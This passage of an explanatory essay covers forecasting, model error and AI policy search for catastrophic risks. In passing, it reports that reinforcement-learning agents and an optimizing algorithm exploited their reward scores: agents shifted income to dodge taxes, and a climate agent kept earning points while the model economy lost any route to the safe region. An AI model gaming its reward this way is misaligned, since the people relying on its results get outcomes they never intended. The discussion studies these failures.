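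ForecastBench also ran its own simple LLM forecasters with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The specialised systems are much better than these simple forecasters, and Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the AIs, although an AI could still look up a public market elsewhere. FutureSearch has made a 6 per cent profit since June by betting $100,000 where its AI disagreed with the market. Copying could not explain that profit, but the record is short. An AI that relies on market prices will be least useful on questions nobody is betting on, which include most of the questions that planners for existential threats need to ask.

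### Forecasts over 25 years

None of these contests covers events more than a few months ahead. The AI company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Yann Riviere, a forecaster there, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check this.

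The best evidence about longer periods comes from human forecasters. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last answers became available in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, covers subjects that do change, but slowly. In both years Tetlock asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

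The study compared specialists with well-educated people who worked in other fields, and both groups with a simple benchmark that gave every case the true average rate of change. The benchmark was demanding because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
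| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9 per cent to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. When specialists put a chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others, so they weren't simply giving every country a higher chance.

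Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Their field was also harder to forecast far ahead, with errors about borders growing about two and a half times as fast over time as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of proliferation are better understood, since building a bomb depends on engineering as well as politics. That fits the record of other models, which also do better where physics limits what can happen.

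The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. Only three countries on the list went on to test weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so a few good guesses about South Asia could account for much of the specialists' success. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose the topics to give forecasters a fair chance. The results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they don't show that people could have forecast the internet or the Covid-19 pandemic.

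Researchers might be able to test AI over such periods without waiting, by training it only on texts written before, say, 1990 and asking it about the decades since. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes removing an AI's knowledge of modern events as the dream experiment for long-range forecasting. But there is much less digital text from before 1990, so a poor result might show only that the AI had too little to learn from. A good result might come from later information leaking into the training data, such as a 2005 introduction in the scanned copy of a 1985 book. Even a clean test would check the AI's forecasts against only one history, in which the Cold War ended peacefully.

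### How a small yearly risk adds up

People often find long-range risks hard to judge because they misjudge how risk accumulates. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 0.99. The chance of getting through two years is 0.99 × 0.99, and for T years it is 0.99 multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one war is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵀ

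A yearly risk of 1 per cent comes to about 22 per cent over 25 years and 63.4 per cent over a century. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100 per cent for the century, which is too high, while using the yearly figure for the whole century would give a result that is far too low. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one peaceful year doesn't make the next any safer. Tetlock and colleagues use the 1 per cent as an illustration, not as an estimate.

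In 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists' average was 5 per cent for the next 10 years and 40 per cent for the next 100. These estimates are consistent, because a 5 per cent risk in each of ten decades compounds to about 40 per cent. The other forecasters' averages were 13 per cent for 10 years but only 42 per cent for 100, although 13 per cent a decade would compound to about 75 per cent. This comparison is rough, because averages across people who disagree don't compound exactly, and some forecasters may have expected the danger to fall.

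The specialists have scored better so far because they estimated a lower risk of nuclear war and none happened. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the ranking on this question would have reversed, with the specialists averaging a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

### Forecasting what a policy would do

A minister deciding whether to stockpile vaccines needs to know how a stockpile would change the risk. A conditional forecast that assumes a stockpile can mislead the minister, because the government may build one in response to signs that a pandemic is more likely.

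Suppose warning signs of a severe pandemic appear in one year out of five. The government stockpiles in 80 per cent of those years and in 10 per cent of calm years. A stockpile halves the risk of a severe pandemic, from 20 to 10 per cent in a year with warning signs and from 2 to 1 per cent in a calm one. Because most stockpiles exist in years with warning signs, the correct conditional forecasts are 7 per cent with a stockpile and 3 per cent without one. A careless reader would conclude that stockpiles more than double the risk.

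The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without the stockpile, given the same starting conditions. Only one of those outcomes can ever be observed, so nobody can score such a forecast directly. Even ordinary conditional forecasts are hard to score, because most of the conditions never come true, and prediction markets then have to refund the bets.

AI could in principle estimate a decision's effect by making separate forecasts for every combination of circumstances, such as warning signs with a stockpile and warning signs without one. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but not for a machine. The method works only if the list includes every circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome. At least one company is trying something like it, according to Astral Codex Ten, but there are no studies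 of how well it works. In tests about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

A computer game avoids the problem of seeing only one history. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. AI players start a game, then the program pauses it and writes a report on the state of the world. A forecaster reads the report and answers questions about later turns, such as whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than they had on turn 60. The game then continues, and the program scores the answers immediately.

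The researchers test causal forecasts by copying a saved game and changing one thing. For example, they might give the Romans a peace treaty in one copy and run each version 100 times. If the Romans survive in 70 games with the treaty and 50 without it, the treaty raises their chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and a forecaster who said 20 was right. Researchers can also use this method to generate as many wars and collapses as they want, whereas real history contains very few.

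*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), an early study using the same benchmark, concludes that more capable language models make worse forecasts when it matters most. The games include sudden shocks such as conquest and regime changes, so a forecaster who projects existing trends too confidently can be badly wrong. If the finding holds outside the game, an institution could not assume that the model with the best average score is also the best at anticipating a catastrophe.

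Freeciv is still far simpler than the real world. Its rules never change, and its players are programs. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on the game, warns that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies. The games are more useful for measuring how much accuracy an AI loses between ordinary questions and causal ones, and that loss might be similar in the real world.

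### Forecasting AI itself

AI progress matters greatly to planners, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

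People who study AI closely have made similar mistakes. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster reviews predictions made that January. By early March, the prediction for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low.

When an event given a 5 per cent chance happens, that alone proves little, since one in twenty such events should happen. Some experts would count the whole run of underestimates as little more than one mistake, because different AI abilities tend to improve together. On this view, forecasters misjudged one trend between 2022 and 2026 and may well do better later. Others suspect that the usual method is wrong for AI. Good forecasters generally start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which the Metaculus prompt also encourages. For AI, people who reasoned from a general theory,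 such as that more computing power brings steady gains, have often done better.

The dispute also matters for planning, because an AI that underestimates how fast AI will advance will probably recommend preparing for a dangerous system too late. Telling it to assume faster progress doesn't seem to fix this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the AI then raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out what else would change.

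### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

In 2022, 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate, took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, while the median expert put it at 6 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at about 0.4 per cent and 3 per cent. The months of argument did little to narrow the differences between the two groups' forecasts.

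In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such figures. Insurers can estimate risk from past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but for extinction by AI there are no past cases to count and no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody has shown that people who are good at forecasting elections are also good at forecasting unique catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people a stronger justification when they restrict what people may do.

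Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. A century without war has a 37 per cent chance if the first is right and a 90 per cent chance if the second is, so it would be only weak evidence about which of them to believe. If war did come, their Brier scores for that year would barely differ, at 0.980 and 0.998, where higher is worse. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which would give 4.6 and 6.9 and so penalise the forecaster who gave the lower risk much more heavily. But that penalty applies only after the catastrophe has happened, so it could never be applied to a forecast of human extinction.

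Tetlock and colleagues also reply to sceptics about long-range forecasts in general. They argue that giving no weight to people with good records requires certainty that their past success has no bearing on the future, and that such certainty is baseless. A government also cannot avoid the question by refusing to name a number, because its spending implies one anyway, as with the cost of carbon.

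The reply justifies giving these forecasts some weight, but not treating 1 per cent as a measurement, especially since the reasoning behind a low figure could be wrong. How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by a fiftieth. It would save $2 billion on average if the risk were 1 per cent and $12 billion if it were 6 per cent, so it would be worth funding on either estimate. If the programme cost $5 billion, the choice would depend on which estimate the government believed, and no forecasting record yet shows which it should believe.

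## How much harm does a small error in the model do?

Superforecasters and specialists could not agree whether the risk of human extinction this century is closer to 1 or 6 per cent. A government might prefer to calculate such a risk from equations, but no model's equations match the world exactly. In some systems the mismatch hardly matters. A model that overstates the length of every road by 1 per cent will overstate a fire engine's journey times by about 1 per cent too. In other systems, an error of that size can ruin a forecast within a few steps.

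### Wrong start, wrong number, wrong equation

A model can have the wrong starting conditions, as when an epidemic model begins with 1,000 infected people in a city that has 3,000. It can have the wrong parameters, which are the fixed numbers in its equations. One example of a parameter is R, the number of people each case infects, which the Imperial College team assumed was 2.4 at the start of the Covid epidemic. A model can also have a structural model error, meaning that its equations have the wrong form. A model in which people never change their behaviour during an epidemic has a structural error, and no value of R will correct it. Many of the objections to DICE and World3 were about structural errors.

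Anyone with a pocket calculator can watch such errors grow, using a rule that ecologists apply to animal populations:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the number of fish in a pond, as a share of the most it can hold, and r sets how fast they breed. If r is 4 and x starts at 0.3, the next value is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. The next five are 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.32. If r is 3.96, which is 1 per cent lower, the values are 0.83, 0.55, 0.98, 0.08, 0.31 and 0.84. The two runs look almost the same for three steps, but after six, the first pond is about a third full and the second is 84 per cent full. The gap grows fastest when there are few fish, because the population then almost quadruples at each step, and so does the difference between the two runs.

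Under the same rule, a small error in r can also stay small. If r is 2, the population settles at 0.5 from almost any starting point, and if r is 1.98, it settles at 0.495. A 1 per cent error in r then causes a 1 per cent error in the answer, however far ahead the forecast goes.

Small errors in the starting point grow in much the same way as errors in r. This is the butterfly effect, and weather forecasters handle it well by running the model many times from slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. They can vary the parameters too, but the method still assumes that the equations are right.

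### A pond with the wrong equation

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, examine what happens when they are slightly wrong. In their thought experiment, two people forecast the fish in a pond, one with the true equation and the other with a close imitation. If y stands for x × (1 − x), the rules simplify to:

Imitation: next x = 4y

Truth: next x = 3.92y + 0.32y²

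From the same starting point, the two rules differ by at most 0.005 after one step. No choice of r makes the imitation match the true rule exactly, because the imitation has no y² term. The table compares this error with the other two kinds.

| | After 1 step | After 6 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 4, starting from 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Starting point changed by 1 per cent (0.303) | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
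| r changed by 1 per cent (3.96) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Equation changed to the "truth" above | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Neither forecaster knows exactly how many fish there are, so each follows 1,024 possible populations close to the real one. They divide the population scale, which runs from 0 to 1, into 32 equal ranges, and the share of the 1,024 that ends up in each range is its forecast probability. After two and four weekly steps the forecasts are similar, but after eight they hardly overlap. By then, the forecaster with the imitation gives high probability to populations that won't occur and almost none to the one that will.

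Frigg and colleagues repeated this for 2,048 randomly chosen starting points. At eight weeks, the imitation gave roughly the right probabilities in about a quarter of cases, and in almost half it was about as misleading as in the first example. The forecaster can't tell which cases are which without knowing the true equation.

More runs would not have helped, because every run used the same wrong rule. Setting 1,000 clocks to slightly different times accounts for uncertainty about the current time, but if they all run fast, their average will be wrong by tomorrow. Similarly, the forecaster using the imitation would make wrong predictions even with a perfect count of the fish.

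Smaller errors in the probabilities can be costly too. The second forecaster next opens a casino that takes bets on the population four weeks ahead, when the forecasts still look good. An outcome with a forecast probability of 1 per cent pays 100 times the stake. If it happens 5 per cent of the time, a £1 bet returns £5 on average. Nine gamblers who know no more than the casino each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes in a different band of probability. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times what they started with. In repeats of the experiment from 2,048 starting points, every casino loses its £1 million within about 40 rounds. An insurer or a government that relies on a model's probabilities is in a similar position to the casino.

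Frigg and colleagues object to handling model error by using many different models and weighting each by how likely it is to be right. They argue that nobody can list all possible models of a system, and that there is no natural way to spread probability over an infinite collection of equations. The true equation may also be missing from the modellers' list.

### Does this happen generally?

One fish pond proves little about climate models, so the wider argument depends on a mathematical property called structural stability. A system has this property if any small enough change to its equation only stretches or bends the pattern of its possible paths, as if it were drawn on a rubber sheet. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale showed that some systems cannot be approximated by any structurally stable one. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model, in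 which effects are not proportional to their causes, should first give a reason to think it is stable. They call their argument a plausibility argument and say they know of no rigorous proof.

Their group calls the problem the hawkmoth effect. Erica Thompson coined the name because hawkmoths are less famous than butterflies and better camouflaged. Eric Winsberg and several co-authors deny that the mathematics shows any such general effect. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), Goodwin and Winsberg describe the group's case as an argument by analogy and question how far the analogy extends to other models.

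Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018) make the more technical reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. A system is not structurally stable if, however close to its equation you look, at least one other equation gives a different pattern of paths. All the other nearby equations might give excellent forecasts. The definition also doesn't specify how large the resulting error is or how soon it appears. The solar system, for example, is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict the planets' positions very well.

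Smale's theorem also doesn't show how common the problem is. Fractions lie as close as you like to every point on the number line, but a point chosen at random will almost never be a fraction. Similarly, knowing which systems lie close to which others doesn't tell us the probability that a particular model will fail. These theorems don't even cover the fish equation, because they require each state to have only one possible predecessor, and in the fish equation 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

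Nabergall and colleagues also doubt that the two fish equations are really close. Almost any formula, if multiplied by a small enough number, can be added to a model with little effect after one step. With so many formulas to choose from, it is easy to find one that ruins the forecast, and they see no reason to think that scientists' actual mistakes resemble it. This is a good objection to generalising from the pond, but it is less convincing about the pond itself, where an ordinary mistake, a value of r that is 1 per cent too low, also ruins the forecast within six steps.

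They accept that structural error sometimes matters more than anything else. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy made landfall in 2012, the European weather model's ensemble predicted that it would come ashore at New York, while an American model's ensemble predicted that it would stay out at sea. Varying the starting conditions did not close the gap. Some climate models predict that global warming will cause the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, while others that treat ocean mixing in a similar way do not. A model that lacked the chemical reactions on polar clouds would not have produced the hole in the ozone layer, however many times it was run.

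But in modellers' experience, most small structural changes make little difference. Nabergall and colleagues therefore want people to judge each model on evidence from its own field rather than presume that models generally fail.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities fit to guide decisions. This is narrower than the 2014 claim that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's forecasts. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Winsberg's side denies that instability in the mathematical sense has to make forecasts much worse.

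In *Climate modelling and structural stability*, the philosopher Vincent Lam (2021) reviews the debate and finds that both sides agree structural error can be a real problem but disagree mainly about how widespread it is. Lam defends research into stability because a model with a different pattern of behaviour from the real climate could mislead planners, even if nobody can quantify the difference. But he doesn't think modellers should have to prove stability before anyone uses their work, since that would probably rule out most climate models.

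Winsberg's side has the stronger mathematical argument, because no theorem shows that a slightly wrong model will usually give bad forecasts. Frigg's side is right on a more practical point. Running one model thousands of times measures only the uncertainty in what the modellers chose to vary, so a narrow spread of results is no evidence that the equation is right.

### Averages can survive when paths do not

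Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day in 2040, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The fish pond has similar regularities. If r is 4, the population is below a quarter of the maximum about a third of the time in the long run, from almost any starting point. Frigg and colleagues found that the forecasts from their two equations hardly overlapped at eight weeks, but were more alike at 16 weeks and closer still at 32. By then both had spread out and were close to the pond's long-run pattern. They were no longer misleading, but they contained little information about any particular week.

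Long-run patterns can also depend on small details. The fish population varies irregularly forever if r is 3.8, but ends up repeating just three values, roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, if r is 3.83. Frigg and colleagues add that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern to return to, because it is changing. Lam cites research by Hawkins and Sutton which found that as forecasts of decade-average surface temperature reach further ahead, differences between models tend to matter more than natural variability.

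The two sides are closer in practice than their mathematical dispute suggests. Frigg and colleagues object to a British project that gave probabilities for details such as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. They accept that people are warming the planet, which follows from basic physics and observations. Nabergall and colleagues also consider regional projections particularly difficult.

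A planner who asks how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet wants an average. But whether a particular crisis ends in nuclear war depends on the course of events, which a detail as small as one misread message could change. An average over many simulated crises might still help a government decide how many hotlines to build, if the simulated crises resemble real ones.

### When a calculation gives one in a billion

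The casino in the thought experiment eventually survived by treating every outcome as at least 20 per cent likely, so it never paid more than five times the stake. Governments can't use that rule for rare catastrophes, because it would make a harmless physics experiment look as dangerous as a nuclear crisis. But they still need to allow for the chance that a very low estimate comes from a bad calculation.

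Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to make one. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A scientific report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if its own argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

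Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the scientists refined their model until it gave a risk of one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. If the model had given 10 per cent, the same chance of a mistake would hardly have changed the total.

When an estimate of risk is already close to zero, practically any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. By the same reasoning, if a model makes catastrophe almost certain, doubt about the argument should lower the estimate.

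Evidence from several fields suggests that a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Some mistakes appear only in extreme conditions. A search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java had a bug that affected only very large lists, and nobody found it for nine years.

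The hawkmoth dispute provides two more examples. Nabergall and colleagues noticed that another paper by Frigg's group used a slightly different true equation but still reported a largest one-step difference of 0.005, when it should have been 0.04. The two versions of the equation differ only by a minus sign in front of the y² term, so the change may be a misprint. Nabergall and colleagues also made an algebra mistake when working out the difference between the original equations, but it doesn't affect their conclusion.

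The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is wrong. In the example above, raising it from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the total to about one in 10,000, while lowering it to one in a million reduces the total to two in a billion. For an asteroid, there is some basis for an estimate, because the Earth is a small target in a very large space even if astronomers have miscalculated the orbit. There is no similar basis for an engineered virus or a new kind of AI, so the formula mostly shows how much the total depends on a guess. That is still useful to a minister who has taken "one in a billion" literally.

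### What AI changes

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. Suppose the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being good enough, and the model and the calculations each have a 99 per cent chance. The chance that at least one fails is then about 2.1 per cent. AI can check units, look for bugs and rewrite the program from scratch to see whether the answers match. If it removed every calculation error, the chance of failure would fall by almost half, to about 1.1 per cent. The remaining risk would lie in the theory and the model, which could leave out an important process even if it were programmed perfectly.

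AI can also vary every assumption in a model to see which ones change the result, which is called sensitivity analysis. According to *Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to teaching the subject, models need such checks because they are fragile and errors in their parameters accumulate as the models grow.

AI's most valuable contribution might be to build rival models with different equations. A second argument reduces the risk from a mistake if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the earlier figures, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion.

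That result assumes that the two arguments are independent. Suppose that whenever the first is flawed, the second has a one in ten chance of being flawed too, because the same AI built both or because the two AI systems that built them were trained on the same papers. The total is then about one in ten million, some 50 times as high as with independent arguments. Asking the AI for 1,000 more models would make little difference if they all left out the same process.

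Models built by people also share errors. The limits that solar forecasters added by hand all raised their cost projections, and even in the successful American Covid ensemble, the models tended to miss the same new waves.

Disagreement between rival models is therefore more informative than agreement. When the two hurricane models disagreed about Sandy, forecasters knew that at least one was wrong and that the difference mattered to New York. If both had predicted that the storm would head out to sea, both might have been making the same mistake. Thompson and Smith argue similarly in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that the variety among climate models may not indicate how likely it is that any of them is good enough for the task. They want scientists to estimate that probability from their knowledge of the physics, state openly that it is a judgement, and publish it with the model's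 results.

An institution can check whether two models share errors by testing them on past cases. If each model gets 20 out of 200 cases badly wrong and their errors are independent, both should fail on about two of the same cases. If they fail together on 15, the second model adds little protection. Where there are no past cases, the institution has to ask who chose each model's equations, what data they used and which AI helped them, and it has reason to pay for at least one model built without AI help.

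## What goes wrong when AI searches a model for the best policy?

A flawed model may score a policy too high or too low. If a computer runs thousands of policies through that model and keeps the one with the best score, it will tend to keep one whose score is too high, so the same flaw can do more harm in a search than in a simulation of a single policy.

A policy search needs a simulator, some levers, a score for the results, and an algorithm that tries many settings of the levers and keeps the best. In *GCAM-Gym*, Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2026) used GCAM, a large model of the world's energy, land, water, economy and climate, as the simulator. The only lever was a worldwide carbon price, which the algorithm could set between 0 and 1,000 dollars a tonne in each of seven five-year periods up to 2060. Counting only whole-dollar prices, there are about 10²¹ possible price paths. A path lost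 points for warming above 1.5 degrees, for cost, for unequal emissions between regions and for jumps in the price of electricity. The most successful algorithm tried only 24 paths in each trial, six at a time, drawing each later batch from near the paths that had scored best.

### Taxes in a toy economy

The best-known experiment of this kind, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), tested income tax policies in a computer game where four or ten AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward and gradually does more of what worked. An agent's reward rose with its income after tax and fell with the work it did. An AI planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten simulated years. The game shared out the revenue equally, and the planner's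 reward was the welfare of the whole group. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique because the agents kept adapting to the taxes, but this is true only within the game, where every agent constantly tries to maximise its own reward.

The researchers first tested the planner on a simpler economy where the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula already gave the best tax rates, and it found nearly the same ones. In the full game with four agents, it beat the formula by 8 per cent on one measure of welfare and by 12 per cent on another, equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2 and 9 per cent. The formula did worse partly because it leaves out trade. When the tax on a high bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest agents lost income even though they didn't pay that tax. The planner also had to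 account for high earners who learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell in low-tax brackets.

The team did test one of its tax policies on people. In the first version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), the AI's taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16 per cent in simulation. That advantage disappeared with paid online participants. The AI's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on the same measure, though better on one that gives more weight to people with low incomes. Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for use as real policy, and in a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the team declined to endorse using its AI policies in actual policymaking.

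Newer versions replace the agents or the planner with LLMs. In *LLM Economist* (2025), an LLM planner starts from the US federal tax brackets, taxes simulated workers with different personas, and reaches about the same welfare as the Saez formula. The planner in *TaxAgent* (2025) does better than the formula, also in simulation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the original planner's lead also depends on people not responding in ways the game leaves out. Real high earners could move abroad, for example.

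### Steering the climate and the economy

In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained an algorithm to steer two simple models of the planet. The smaller one has three variables: excess carbon in the air, economic output, and knowledge of renewable energy. At each step the algorithm could promote renewable energy with taxes and subsidies, slow economic growth, do both, or neither. It had to keep carbon below a danger level and output above a minimum.

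The algorithm found several ways to stay within both limits, which researchers using another method had deemed impossible. It slowed growth and promoted renewables together at first, then relied mainly on promoting renewables. In the second model, which has seven variables, it initially favoured paths with no intervention between years 20 and 60. These looked safe for decades but broke the carbon limit after year 100, and the algorithm needed many more attempts to learn to act early. If the score had covered only the first century, acting early would not have improved it.

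The outcome also depended on how the researchers rewarded success. When the reward grew with distance from the limits, the algorithm always steered toward an economy based on renewables. When it earned a point for every step within the limits, some runs ended in an economy that still burned fossil fuels and stayed barely inside them. Those runs kept earning points, but in the model the economy could no longer reach the safe region. The algorithm allowed this because the score included no reward for keeping that option open.

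Strnad and colleagues tested the strategies only in the two models. In the smaller one, the safe region leads to economic output that grows forever, because no equation limits it. The same strategy would have had very different results in World3, where resources are limited. GCAM is much more detailed than either model in that study, but the policies in *GCAM-Gym* have also been tested only in simulation.

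### A social network in a sandbox

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies policy search to a simulated social network whose users are LLM agents trained on real Twitter posts. The search algorithm chooses which posts to recommend to whom and how likely each user's posts are to be shown. One neural network predicts the reward from each possible action, and a second estimates how wrong that prediction may be, so that the algorithm also tries actions whose rewards are uncertain. After each round, both neural networks learn from what the agents did.

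In one test, a fifth of the agents began by posting a false claim about a gun register. The share of misinformation reached 40 per cent without the learned policy, 24 per cent with it, and 26 and 30 per cent with two simpler algorithms. In another test, the aim was to get people on opposite sides of the abortion debate to interact without abuse. The share of interactions between the two sides rose from 4 to 56 per cent, and abusive language fell.

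Huang and colleagues found that the agents matched real users' type of action about 66 per cent of the time, but they did not try the policies on a real network. A possible side effect appeared in the abortion test, where the agents' average opinion moved from almost neutral to 0.38 in favour of anti-abortion laws, on a scale from −1 to 1. This may have been chance, since the average stayed near neutral in a separate set of runs. But the score took no account of which side gained, so the algorithm was not penalised for such a shift. A company or government using the method could therefore change public opinion without intending to.

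### Why the winner disappoints

Even with an unbiased simulator, a search will usually overestimate how well its chosen policy will work. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when estimates contain errors, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than expected. An option can rank first because it is good or because its error was favourable, and usually both contribute.

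Suppose all the policies are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much the highest estimate exceeds that policy's true value, on average.

| Number of policies | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 100,000 lives, the best-looking of 1,000 policies that save no one will appear to save about 320,000 people. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies, reaching only about 6 standard deviations for a billion. It is smaller when the policies share the same errors, as similar policies tested in the same simulator often do.

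When the policies differ in true value, the overestimate shrinks, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a mistake in their original simulation. With three options, each better than the next by one standard deviation of the error, the average overestimate is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice. The harm comes when a government believes the estimate and, for instance, cancels its other precautions because the plan seems to make them unnecessary.

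### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards a prior, which is what someone would have expected before doing the analysis. In the simplest case:

corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, works through this for two charities. The prior mean is zero lives saved per million dollars, and the true results have a standard deviation of 100. If the errors in the first charity's estimate have a standard deviation of 50, w is 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If the errors in the second's have a standard deviation of 200, w is 0.2, and an estimate of 600 lives becomes 120. The second charity then ranks below the first, despite its much higher original estimate.

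The correction therefore changes which option ranks first as well as how good it looks. titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half well measured and half speculative, where the two groups' true results were equally good on average. Picking the highest raw estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. With the correction, the choice between the best-looking charity of each kind was right about 75 per cent of the time. Most policies against existential threats are speculative in this sense, so a search that ranks them alongside well-tested health programmes by raw estimates will tend to overrate them.

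*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* applies the same reasoning to a claim that some work on existential risk from AI has astronomical value, and concludes that a charity evaluator is right to be somewhat sceptical. Readers objected that nobody knows which prior to use. The objection is serious because a prior based on ordinary policies would discount a correct warning about an unprecedented catastrophe almost as readily as a false one.

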